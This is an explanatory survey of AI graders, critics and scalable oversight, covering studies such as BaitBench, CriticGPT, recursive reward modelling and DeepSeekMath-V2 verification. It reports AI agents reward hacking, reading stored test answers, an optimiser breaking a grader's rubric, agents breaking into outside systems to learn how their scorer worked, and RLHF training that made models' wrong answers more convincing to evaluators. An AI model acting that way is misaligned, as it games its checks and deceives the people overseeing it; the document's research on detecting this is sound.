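People are the usual alternative to an AI grader, and they also make mistakes. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared human and AI grades with expert scores. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 school essays after a short training module, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded the same 48 answers about laboratory techniques. GPT-4.1 graded the same material from a single rubric.

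Dev and colleagues measured error as the average distance from the expert score, expressed as a percentage of the scale. On essays, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the non-experts', a statistically significant difference. On biology, it was 1.5 points lower, which was not significant; the gap was 5.3 points before the researchers adjusted for differences between individual graders. They calculated that the samples were too small to reliably detect differences below about 3.5 points for essays and 8 points for biology, and they therefore call the comparison a small preliminary pilot. They are also inconsistent about whether the human graders were discouraged from using outside resources.

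The difference in cost is much clearer. Grading 47 essays cost about $300 with a human grader at RAND's rates and 19 cents with GPT-4.1. At a crowdworking platform's rates, GPT-4.1 would still have been more than 400 times cheaper. More elaborate grading methods generally did not help. On HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 9.8% with the plain rubric, 43.6% with a rubric expanded by another prompt, and 46.9% with instructions rewritten by an automatic optimiser. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimiser overfitted to the artificial examples it was tuned on.

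The study supports replacing non-experts with an AI grader for work of this kind, but not replacing experts, because their scores were the standard for judging the grader. The test material was essays by school pupils and biology answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model, and nobody had optimised either to score well with the grader. The grader's errors might have been much larger on answers from a policy trained against GPT-4.1.

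### Agreement on difficult cases

*BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) used graders for something harder, deciding whether an AI agent had cheated. Seven agents built models to predict values in a data table, and each task contained a shortcut that raised the public test score but failed on hidden data. In one task, several rows came from the same source, so an agent could look up a source's past values instead of learning to predict new ones. The graders, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, examined the code, the record of the agent's work, and the public and hidden scores, then judged whether the final solution was reward hacking.

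The two graders agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. On tasks whose data contained no pattern to learn, the graders still agreed 86.4% of the time, but kappa was only 0.52 because they considered most of these runs honest and would often have agreed by chance.

Prasad and colleagues then chose 31 runs, most of them difficult, and had people label them without seeing the graders' verdicts. After unclear cases were excluded, 25 remained, and each grader matched the human label in 19 of them (76%). The graders agreed with each other on 23 cases and matched the human label in 18 of those. These figures imply that each grader made six errors, five of which were shared. If the errors had been independent, the graders would typically have shared only one or two.

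The researchers chose difficult cases, so they rightly call this a targeted audit rather than an estimate of accuracy. It still shows that two graders from different companies can agree almost all the time and still provide little protection against each other's mistakes. The hidden test data offer some support for the overall result. On the two tasks with a pattern to learn, the typical loss of performance on hidden data was 1.005 for runs judged to be hacking and 0.012 for the others. The graders had seen these scores, so this comparison is a consistency check rather than independent confirmation.

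### The grading rule can decide the result

Some disagreements remain even when the facts are clear, because they depend on how reward hacking is defined. In BaitBench's tasks without a pattern, agents frequently read the test answers and used them to compare candidate models, which the instructions prohibited. The grading prompt counted a run as reward hacking only if the final solution benefited, so the graders flagged 16.3% of these runs. Counting any use of the answers would have produced a much higher rate from the same evidence.

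METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI agents, reported an even larger effect in June 2026. It estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. A more accurate grader could not settle which figure to use. A developer has to decide what counts as success before training, because a policy rewarded for successes achieved by cheating would learn to cheat.

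### Held-out graders and expert spot checks

Once training begins, the simplest safeguard is a held-out grader, which scores samples of the policy's output but never contributes to the reward. If the training score rises while the held-out score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training grader. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel of three models as the held-out grader, and proposed the self-internalisation gap as a signal that takes less compute.

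A held-out grader becomes less independent each time a developer acts on its scores. A developer who uses those scores to pick the best of 20 saved versions of a policy will tend to pick one that the grader overrates, just as best-of-n sampling favours overrated responses. The final evaluation therefore needs a grader or experts whose judgements played no part in earlier decisions.

Expert checks can detect mistakes that every AI grader misses, but small checks are imprecise. If experts approve 70% of 100 responses at one check, a fall of up to about 13 points in the approval rate at the next check could be due to chance. Detecting a real fall of 5 points would usually take about 1,400 responses per check. Using the same prompts each time reduces the noise. Experts can also check only the responses that the grader accepted. This measures what share of the rewards goes to bad work, but it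 doesn't show how many good responses the grader rejected.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what such checks caught in systems for reviewing contracts and code. These systems improved themselves by rewriting prompts, without changing any model's parameters, but their failures resemble reward hacking in training. In one case, an AI optimiser replaced a grader's rubric with a meaningless placeholder. The grader's output became unreadable, so the software recorded a score of 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken prompt.

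In another case, agents found stored copies of the answers and passed every test, although their true success rate was 68%. Wahi now isolates agents from such files and adds *canary cases*, which no agent can pass without cheating, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. He also keeps a frozen set of test cases hidden from the optimiser and issues a warning whenever the training score rises but the frozen-set score doesn't. Mechanical checks can overrule the AI grader's approval, but not vice versa. This report comes from one engineer and uses test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

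AI agents can try to gain access to the system that scores them. During a July 2026 security evaluation, agents broke into an outside company's systems. METR concluded in August that the break-in seemed mainly aimed at learning how the agents' scorer worked.

### Keeping the policy's reasoning out of the reward

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it keeps graders from seeing the reasoning that many policies write out before they answer. Reading this reasoning might help a grader detect a plan to cheat. But if the reward depended on it, the policy could get a higher reward by writing innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating, and developers would lose one of their best ways of detecting cheating.

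BaitBench provides some evidence that what an agent writes can change without its behaviour changing. In 59% of the 681 runs that both graders judged to be reward hacking, the agent's notes named the shortcut or questioned the method. Prasad and colleagues also ran each task with a warning against invalid shortcuts, which lowered the rate of reward hacking by only 6 points. Among agents that cheated with and without the warning, the share that explicitly called the method invalid rose from 10% to 27%, but they still submitted the solution. These notes were in the agents' visible output. The warning was only a line of instructions, and training on a reward for acceptable explanations would presumably have a stronger effect.

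A grader that isn't shown the reasoning may accept cheating that isn't visible in the final answer. Developers can recover some of the lost information by having a separate monitor read the reasoning and alert people, without using its verdict in the reward. But if developers respond to each alert by adjusting the reward until the alerts stop, the monitor still influences the reward indirectly, and training also selects for policies whose reasoning looks innocent.

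## AI critics that help people grade

Held-out graders and expert spot checks are only as reliable as the human verdicts they depend on. When the work is difficult, people in a hurry may approve an answer because it looks right. A *critic* is a model that points out faults in a response so that a person or another model can grade it better.

### How training makes wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem.

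The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a different reward model each time. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

People then judged output from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes per program, which they could run. They earned more for correct verdicts.

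| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, so they would have done better by guessing between the two answers.

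Evaluators put in as much effort as before, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, it argued consistently and invented plausible evidence. The programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer obvious mistakes, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading it. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed when the evaluator tested it.

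Training on the true answers instead made the models more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The exact rates depend on the time limits, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, but much real labelling is at least as hurried. A developer who spot-checks a few answers could be fooled in the same way.

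### Training a critic to point out flaws

Critics are meant to help people grade because checking a specific complaint is often easier than finding the flaw. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of a summary that describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the setting is actually a video game, which a reader can confirm from a single line of the story.

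Saunders and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained their critic by imitation:

1. People write summaries of one aspect of a text, and a model learns to do the same.
2. People read the model's summaries, decide whether each has a flaw and write critiques.
3. A new version of the model learns to write critiques too, and people judge whether they are valid and helpful.
4. The final model learns all these tasks together, so it can write a critique and also predict whether people will find it helpful.

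In the main experiment, people listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by predicted helpfulness, which they could adopt and edit. Those with help found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. With help, people found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor.

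A longer list of complaints could simply mean people had become less discriminating. To check, the researchers had some writers plant a hard-to-detect flaw in their summaries. People with help found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. The writers also judged every critique of their misleading summaries, and considered 71% of those written with help valid, compared with 73% of those written without it. With help, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Together, these figures imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4.

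This is good evidence that the critic found real flaws, but weaker evidence about work that people can't judge, because people could evaluate these summaries without help in about ten minutes.

### What a model can produce, recognise and explain

A critic helps only with flaws it can put into words. To see how much this leaves out, Saunders and colleagues measured three abilities of the same model on one scale:

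- *Produce*: take one answer from the model.
- *Recognise*: sample two answers and keep the one that the model rates as less likely to be flawed.
- *Explain*: sample two answers, have the model criticise both, and keep the one with the less serious critique, as judged by people.

People then compare the kept answer with the first one sampled. A perfect choice between two answers wins 75% of the time. Half the time it keeps the first answer, which counts as half a win, and half the time it keeps a better one. Suppose a model wins 65% of comparisons when it chooses by recognising flaws and 58% when it chooses by explaining them. The 7-point gap suggests that the model can detect some flaws that it can't explain convincingly to people.

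Models were better at recognizing weak summaries than at explaining what was wrong with them, and the gap did not close as models grew. Among the artificial tasks, they were also better at recognizing flaws than explaining them on a logic puzzle, but the reverse was true on addition and reading comprehension. A model may have learned only that weak summaries tend to be written in a certain style, so a gap doesn't prove that it detected a specific flaw and left it out of its explanation.

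Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own answers improved faster. Saunders and colleagues warn that this trend might disappear if reinforcement learning trained models both to answer and to criticise. Wen's later results make that warning more serious, since reinforcement learning taught the models Wen studied to hide their mistakes from evaluators.

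### Bugs planted for the critic to find

OpenAI's next critic did use reinforcement learning. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model for reviewing code. They trained and used it as follows:

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to a program that a model has written and describes it as if in a code review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
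2. The contractor rates three critiques by models alongside the original description of the bug.
3. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and PPO trains the critic against it.
4. When the critic reviews a program, a search procedure generates 28 candidate critiques. It picks the one with the highest reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage of code that the critique quotes.

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. Planted bugs give raters something definite to check. Without them, raters agreed less often about which critique was better, and critics trained only on unaltered programs did far worse in automated tests.

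Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the errors had occurred naturally, and in more than 80% of cases with planted bugs. The natural errors were probably easier for people, because a contractor had already caught each one. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent 50 minutes on a critique. They still made fewer comments than the models, and sometimes lacked knowledge that a task required, such as familiarity with a particular software library.

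CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections more often than people did. In another condition, contractors started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They invented fewer bugs than it did, but still more than people working without it. The contractors deleted comments more often than they added them, which means much of their contribution was removing false claims.

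McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of these answers. The critic seems to have found some real problems, but the comparison exaggerates its effect on human judgement. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and the contractors had read the critique before rating them.

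The percentages describe models that are several generations old. A more lasting concern is that the critic was trained on people's ratings, so it can learn to write critiques that merely look right. Critics of critics would have the same problem. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could replace some human biases with new, consistent ones that degrade training. They didn't test this by training a policy on critic-assisted labels, because it would have been too expensive.

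### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Later research at Google DeepMind focused on how people use the help they receive. Bridgers (2024) explained in the talk *Scalable Oversight* that average accuracy is not enough, because it can rise even when people both over-rely and under-rely on the AI. With *over-reliance*, help improves people's judgements when the AI is right but worsens them when it is wrong. With *under-reliance*, people reject correct help.

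Bridgers had no results at the time, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues later published experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences by searching the web, selecting quotations and reasoning about each claim before giving a verdict. It repeated this process 50 times for each sentence and took the most common verdict, using the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

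The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

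The researchers then gave people different parts of the fact-checker's output for the 280 difficult sentences. Only the version with the search results and selected quotations, but without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved their average accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that was not significant.

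Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on only about 60% of these sentences, so a loss of about 22 points on the others would cancel the 15-point gain. Showing two opposing arguments avoided over-reliance but didn't help either.

In a further round, the majority vote of people shown the quotations was 84.5% accurate on the difficult sentences, which raised combined accuracy to 91.3%. The quotations probably don't explain all of the improvement, because many of these people had already taken part in earlier rounds, while the comparison figure of 89.3% came from the first round. When the researchers later tested more practised raters, individuals working alone scored 82.7%, and the combination of people and AI reached 90.3% without any assistance. The quotations no longer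 made a significant difference, and showing the full output with the verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the 91.3%. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

Telling people to think harder doesn't dependably reduce over-reliance. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in AI-written plans and drafts, some of which had none. Those prompted about the AI's assumptions had the lowest estimated accuracy, below those who received no prompt. "What if" prompts did better than no prompt, so the wording may matter, but the ordering alone doesn't show that either effect is reliable.

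### An AI review for every paper

The largest trial of AI criticism took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar each.

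The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search for related research. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

The organisers surveyed authors and committee members. Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 were about AI reviews and the rest were about human reviews. Among respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% found them not useful. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. They also considered AI reviews more likely to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor issues.

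These are opinions from people who chose to respond, and they don't establish that the criticisms were correct. Tone can also affect such ratings. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of 38 sessions with another AI reviewer, users preferred constructively framed criticism.

Biswas and colleagues separately tested how well the review system detects weaknesses. They used a language model to insert 783 weaknesses into papers from the previous year's conference, ran the system on the altered papers, and had a judge model check whether each review identified the planted weakness. The full system identified 63.9%, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt asking for a review. It identified 76.4% of weaknesses in correctness but only 44.8% of those in significance. This fits the most common complaint in the survey's written comments, that AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly.

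The benchmark shows that the more elaborate system finds more planted weaknesses. It doesn't compare the systems with human reviewers or count false criticisms, so a review that objected to everything would score well. Only 13.8% of committee respondents to the survey said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and neither the survey nor the benchmark measured whether committee members made better decisions.

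### Does a critic remove errors or move them?

A persuasive critic could stop people from accepting faulty answers but also lead them to reject sound ones. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are faulty. A person working alone accepts 25 faulty answers and rejects 5 sound ones, making 30 errors. With a critic that writes a convincing complaint about almost every answer, the same person accepts 10 faulty answers and rejects 20 sound ones, which is still 30 errors. An experiment that counted only the faulty answers caught would show a rise from 25 to 40.

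The errors that critiques introduce may also be more harmful for training. If several people read the same mistaken critique, they are more likely to make the same mistake, and majority voting can't remove shared mistakes, whether the graders are people or AIs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the extreme case, in which a persuasive explanation leads raters to defer to the AI every time, so the human adds nothing.

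A shared critique could also make people's ratings more alike if they rely on it instead of reading the work. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, had four people assess an AI critique of one borderline paper. All four found this easier than ordinary reviewing, and only two chose to consult the paper. A trial with one paper can't show whether ratings converge, but people who don't read the paper have little besides the critique to base a rating on.

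The larger studies give the objection partial support. Saunders and colleagues showed that people with AI assistance found more real flaws, but not how often they marked down sound summaries. McAleese and colleagues measured false claims in critiques, but not how many ended up in the final labels. Jain and colleagues came closest to measuring the trade-off. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict together, they made fewer errors where the AI was right and more where it was wrong. Seeing quotations reduced errors overall, at least among less practised raters.

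To tell the two effects apart, an experiment needs some answers known to be faulty and some known to be sound. Researchers would randomly assign people to work with or without the critic, then count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately. They would also split the results by whether the critic was right, and include enough misleading critiques to measure how often people follow them. *Tailored to you* (2026) takes a similar approach in a task where people list uses for an object. Half of the AI's 20 suggestions are impossible, and the researchers count how many of those each person adopts. In peer review, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) calls for studies of whether reviewers catch AI errors or pass them on.

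The faulty answers should include some from a policy trained to win approval from similar evaluators, since Wen's results show these are harder to judge than ordinary mistakes. Some people should see the same critique and others different ones, to reveal whether sharing a critic leads people to make the same errors. The most direct test would train one policy on assisted labels and another on unassisted ones, and have experts with ample time compare the results. If the critic had only changed which errors people make, the policy trained on assisted labels might earn more approval from people using that critic without experts rating it any higher.

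## Recursive reward modelling: using trained models to grade their successors

A critic trained on work that people can judge may help them with work that is slightly too hard to judge alone. Leike and colleagues proposed repeating this step, so that each trained model helps people evaluate its successor. They called the procedure *recursive reward modelling* and meant it for output that people can't assess by themselves, such as machine code or a plan to release a new gene into an ecosystem.

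### The procedure, and how it would judge a novel

The procedure runs as follows:

1. People evaluate the output of a first model, A1, on a task they can judge without help. A reward model learns from their evaluations, and A1 trains against it.
2. People turn to a harder task and use A1 to help them evaluate the output of a new model, A2.
3. A reward model learns from these assisted evaluations, and A2 trains against it.
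4. A2 helps people evaluate the output of A3 on a harder task still, and so on.

The help can be a summary, background information, an interpretation of the new model's internal state, or the solution to a subproblem the person hands over. A1 therefore learns to assist with evaluation, a different task from the one A2 learns. Leike and colleagues thought training all the models together, perhaps as copies of one network, might work better in practice, so that each helper practises on the kind of output it will later assess.

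The main example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Without help, a person would have to read every novel it produces in order to reward it. Assistants therefore summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each task covers one aspect of the book and involves writing far less text than a novel. Most educated people could do these tasks, so people can train the assistants in the ordinary way, for instance by comparing two plot summaries of a book they have read. The person then reads a few short reports and scores the novel, and the reward model learns from that score.

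The score reflects only what the assistants report on. If none of them checks whether chapters copy an existing book, the policy can raise its reward by copying. Rubrics that omit important faults cause the same problem. Leike and colleagues accept that the evaluation has to be divided exhaustively, because the new model may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest applying the method to the division itself, with one model proposing how to divide the evaluation and another pointing out what the proposal omits.

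With each round, people do a smaller share of the evaluating and their judgements become more general. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which managers assess only the people who report to them and a chief executive directs the whole. The method could fail as such a company might, if middle managers all reward the same kind of bad work and the chief executive sees only good reports.

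### Breaking up the task itself

Shortly before, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei had proposed *iterated amplification* in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). This method builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes its simplest form. A person answers questions with the help of a model M, and the two together are called Amp(M). M learns to imitate Amp(M)'s answers. The person then works with the improved M, which makes Amp(M) better, and the process repeats.

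Leike and colleagues show how to divide a question with the example "How many pineapples are there in Denmark?" A person can split it into the population, the number of pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and the time a pineapple spends in storage. If the answers are 6 million, one pineapple and one week, the estimate is 6 million divided by 52, or about 115,000. A model that has imitated many such answers can give the estimate directly, so the person can use that estimate to help answer a larger question. If every question has three parts, then after five rounds a single answer covers 3⁵, or 243, of the smallest questions.

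In this version, people break up the task, whereas in recursive reward modelling they break up the evaluation and leave the policy free to do the task in any way that earns a good score. People can judge a novel without knowing how to write one, and the policy may find methods that no expert would have thought of. Leike and colleagues regard their method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. They expect a model that imitates an expert's reasoning to be easier to interpret and trust, but possibly less competitive, since it depends on the quality of that reasoning. Christiano and colleagues tested their method in algorithmic environments, where it learned complex behaviour efficiently. Such tests can't show whether people can divide up questions that have no obvious parts.

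### Is evaluating easier than producing?

Recursive reward modelling needs each helper's task to be simpler than the task it helps to evaluate. If evaluating work were as hard as producing it, a helper would have to be as capable as A2 to assess A2's work, and people would have gained nothing by training the helper first.

Leike and colleagues find support for the assumption in complexity theory. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Computer scientists widely believe that this gap between finding and checking is real. With help from a model, a person can check answers to a wider range of questions. For example, to check whether there is a plan that survives every objection, one model proposes a plan, a second model proposes the strongest objection to it, and the person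 judges only that plan against that objection. Each further model adds another such layer.

The analogy is limited because these problems have, by definition, solutions that are quick to check, and the theory can't establish that a business strategy or a research paper resembles them. For research, Leike and colleagues argue more practically that writing an excellent paper takes brilliance and hard work, while a large network of peer reviewers routinely assesses the results.

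Leike has defended the assumption several times since. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he calls it "a very general principle that holds across many domains", including alignment research. He repeated the claim about alignment research in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents the assumption as the common theme of the various proposals for scalable oversight. In another talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike conceded that there are counterexamples. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than working out whether a scribble is your signature. He replied that the principle only has to hold for the tasks we care about, and that it does hold for academic research.

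Three kinds of case make this doubtful even for research:

- *Subtle flaws.* One wrong line can ruin a long program or proof, so an evaluator has to rule out mistakes everywhere. This can take as long as doing the work again.
- *Late effects.* The assumption concerns the evaluation of outcomes. Someone who scores a five-year plan on the day it is written has no outcome to evaluate and must make a forecast, which may require as much insight as writing the plan.
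- *Work built to please its judges.* Training on people's approval removes the flaws they notice and leaves the ones they miss. The experiment described earlier, in which training made a model's wrong answers more convincing, is an example.

Leike and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the problem of subtle flaws, because assistants can divide up the search for them. For work designed to please the evaluator, they recommend collecting new feedback during training and using models that search for the reward model's weaknesses, but these measures help only if someone eventually notices the exploit. They also list delayed effects as a reason evaluators need assistance, but no assistant can supply an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Waiting for real results would work, but each label would take five years.

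*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* also lowers the requirement. It aims to align one system capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can, so the assumption needs to hold only for the research this system does. It may not hold even for all of that research, because, as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out, some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. For example, a reviewer can rerun an experiment but has no comparable way to check a judgement about what the experiment implies for a more capable model.

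### Critiques of critiques

If evaluating work is easier than producing it, then evaluating a critique should be easier than writing one, since a critique is also a piece of work. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea and its extension to further levels in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. One person answers a multiple-choice question and explains the answer. To write a critique, another person reads two such answers, compares them and gives a final answer. For a critique of critiques, someone reads two answers and two critiques of them before deciding.

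The 32 participants were graduates, most with experience in labelling data. Each of the five tasks had 64 questions. Higher levels take more labour because somebody has to write the earlier answers and critiques, so the researchers also calculated the accuracy of a majority vote among simpler judgements for about the same total effort. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote at similar effort |
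|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service test | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rises at every level, but most of the gain over one person answering alone comes from pooling several people's work. One question is worth 1.6 percentage points, so critiques of critiques beat the best vote by two or three questions in mathematics and by at most one in the other tasks. Time is better evidence than accuracy that the work becomes easier. In Chinese reading, the typical question took 17.8 minutes to answer and 10.3 minutes at the level of critiques of critiques. Time also fell in three other tasks but rose slightly in mathematics. A further level, tested only in English and mathematics, beat the best vote by 3.9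 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics.

The researchers then had people judge answers and critiques by Qwen2.5 models on harder questions, where the models were more accurate than the participants. On the mathematics questions, participants scored 43.8% alone and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 63.3%. People who read two of the model's answers scored 68.8%, and those who also read its critiques scored 70.3%. With another level of critiques, the score fell to 65.6%. Across two tasks and two model sizes, people did better than the model output they were judging in 10 of 12 comparisons, but they scored lower with the extra level of critiques than without it in three of four cases. The researchers had also removed every question on which the model was always right or always wrong, so participants never saw questions where the model gives the same wrong answer every time and all the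 critiques would start from it.

When models judged models, critiques rarely improved on the original answers. Qwen2.5-14B almost always agreed with the answers it read. It was right 98.4% of the time when both answers were right and 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. When only one was right, it chose correctly in 55.5% of cases, barely better than chance, and two more levels of critique lowered this to 52.3%. These were small models with no special training as critics, but the result still shows that adding levels helps little when the model at each level can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

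### A grader, a checker and a prover

The closest existing case to recursive reward modelling is a system for writing mathematical proofs in ordinary language, described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare. The system therefore needs a grader that can assess an argument, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained models specifically for this.

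The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. A grader, which the researchers call the verifier, learned to list a proof's faults and then give a score. Its initial reward was

format × (1 − |its score − the expert's score|)

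where format is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert marked 0 thus earns 0.5.

This reward takes no account of the listed faults. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that gives it 0 earns the full reward even if every fault it names is invented. To close this gap, experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and a second model learned from them to judge whether the named faults exist and justify the score. Shao and colleagues call this *meta-verification*: grading a grader's stated reasons as well as its score. The verifier's reward became

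format × (1 − |its score − the expert's score|) × quality of its analysis

so that a correct score with invented reasons now earns nothing.

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores remained as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier's judgement was also part of the training reward, the increase shows that the verifier learned to produce analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. Experts would have to grade a fresh sample to show how much the analyses actually improved.

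The prover trained against this verifier. It had to write a proof, then an analysis of its own proof with a score, and it received

format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment)

in which the self-assessment term is

(1 − |its own score − the verifier's score|) × quality of its self-analysis

The second part discourages the prover from calling flawed work correct. Shao and colleagues had found that a prover tended to do this when asked to assess its own work, even when the verifier easily found the faults. The table shows the reward for several cases, assuming the self-analysis gets full marks for quality.

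| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that admits a fault always does better than one that denies it, and does better still if it repairs the fault before finishing.

### When AI labels replace the experts

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find and experts needed longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to read, which is the assisted evaluation that Leike and colleagues had described. Then they automated the labelling:

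1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives several verdicts on whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof receives that score. If no reported fault holds up, it receives a 1. In the remaining cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

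In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

Repeating the analysis works well against faults that the verifier sometimes catches. If the verifier detects a subtle fault in only 10% of attempts, 64 independent attempts will all miss it 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of fault, more attempts don't help. The flawed proof receives a 1, and the next verifier learns from it that such proofs are correct.

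This makes the outside check important. For the final test, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs per problem, wrote 64 analyses of each, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematical experts then graded the highest-scoring proof. They found that the system solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Two training rounds without human labels had therefore not ruined the prover. Some other results rely on the system's own verifier, including a comparison in which its proofs did better than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

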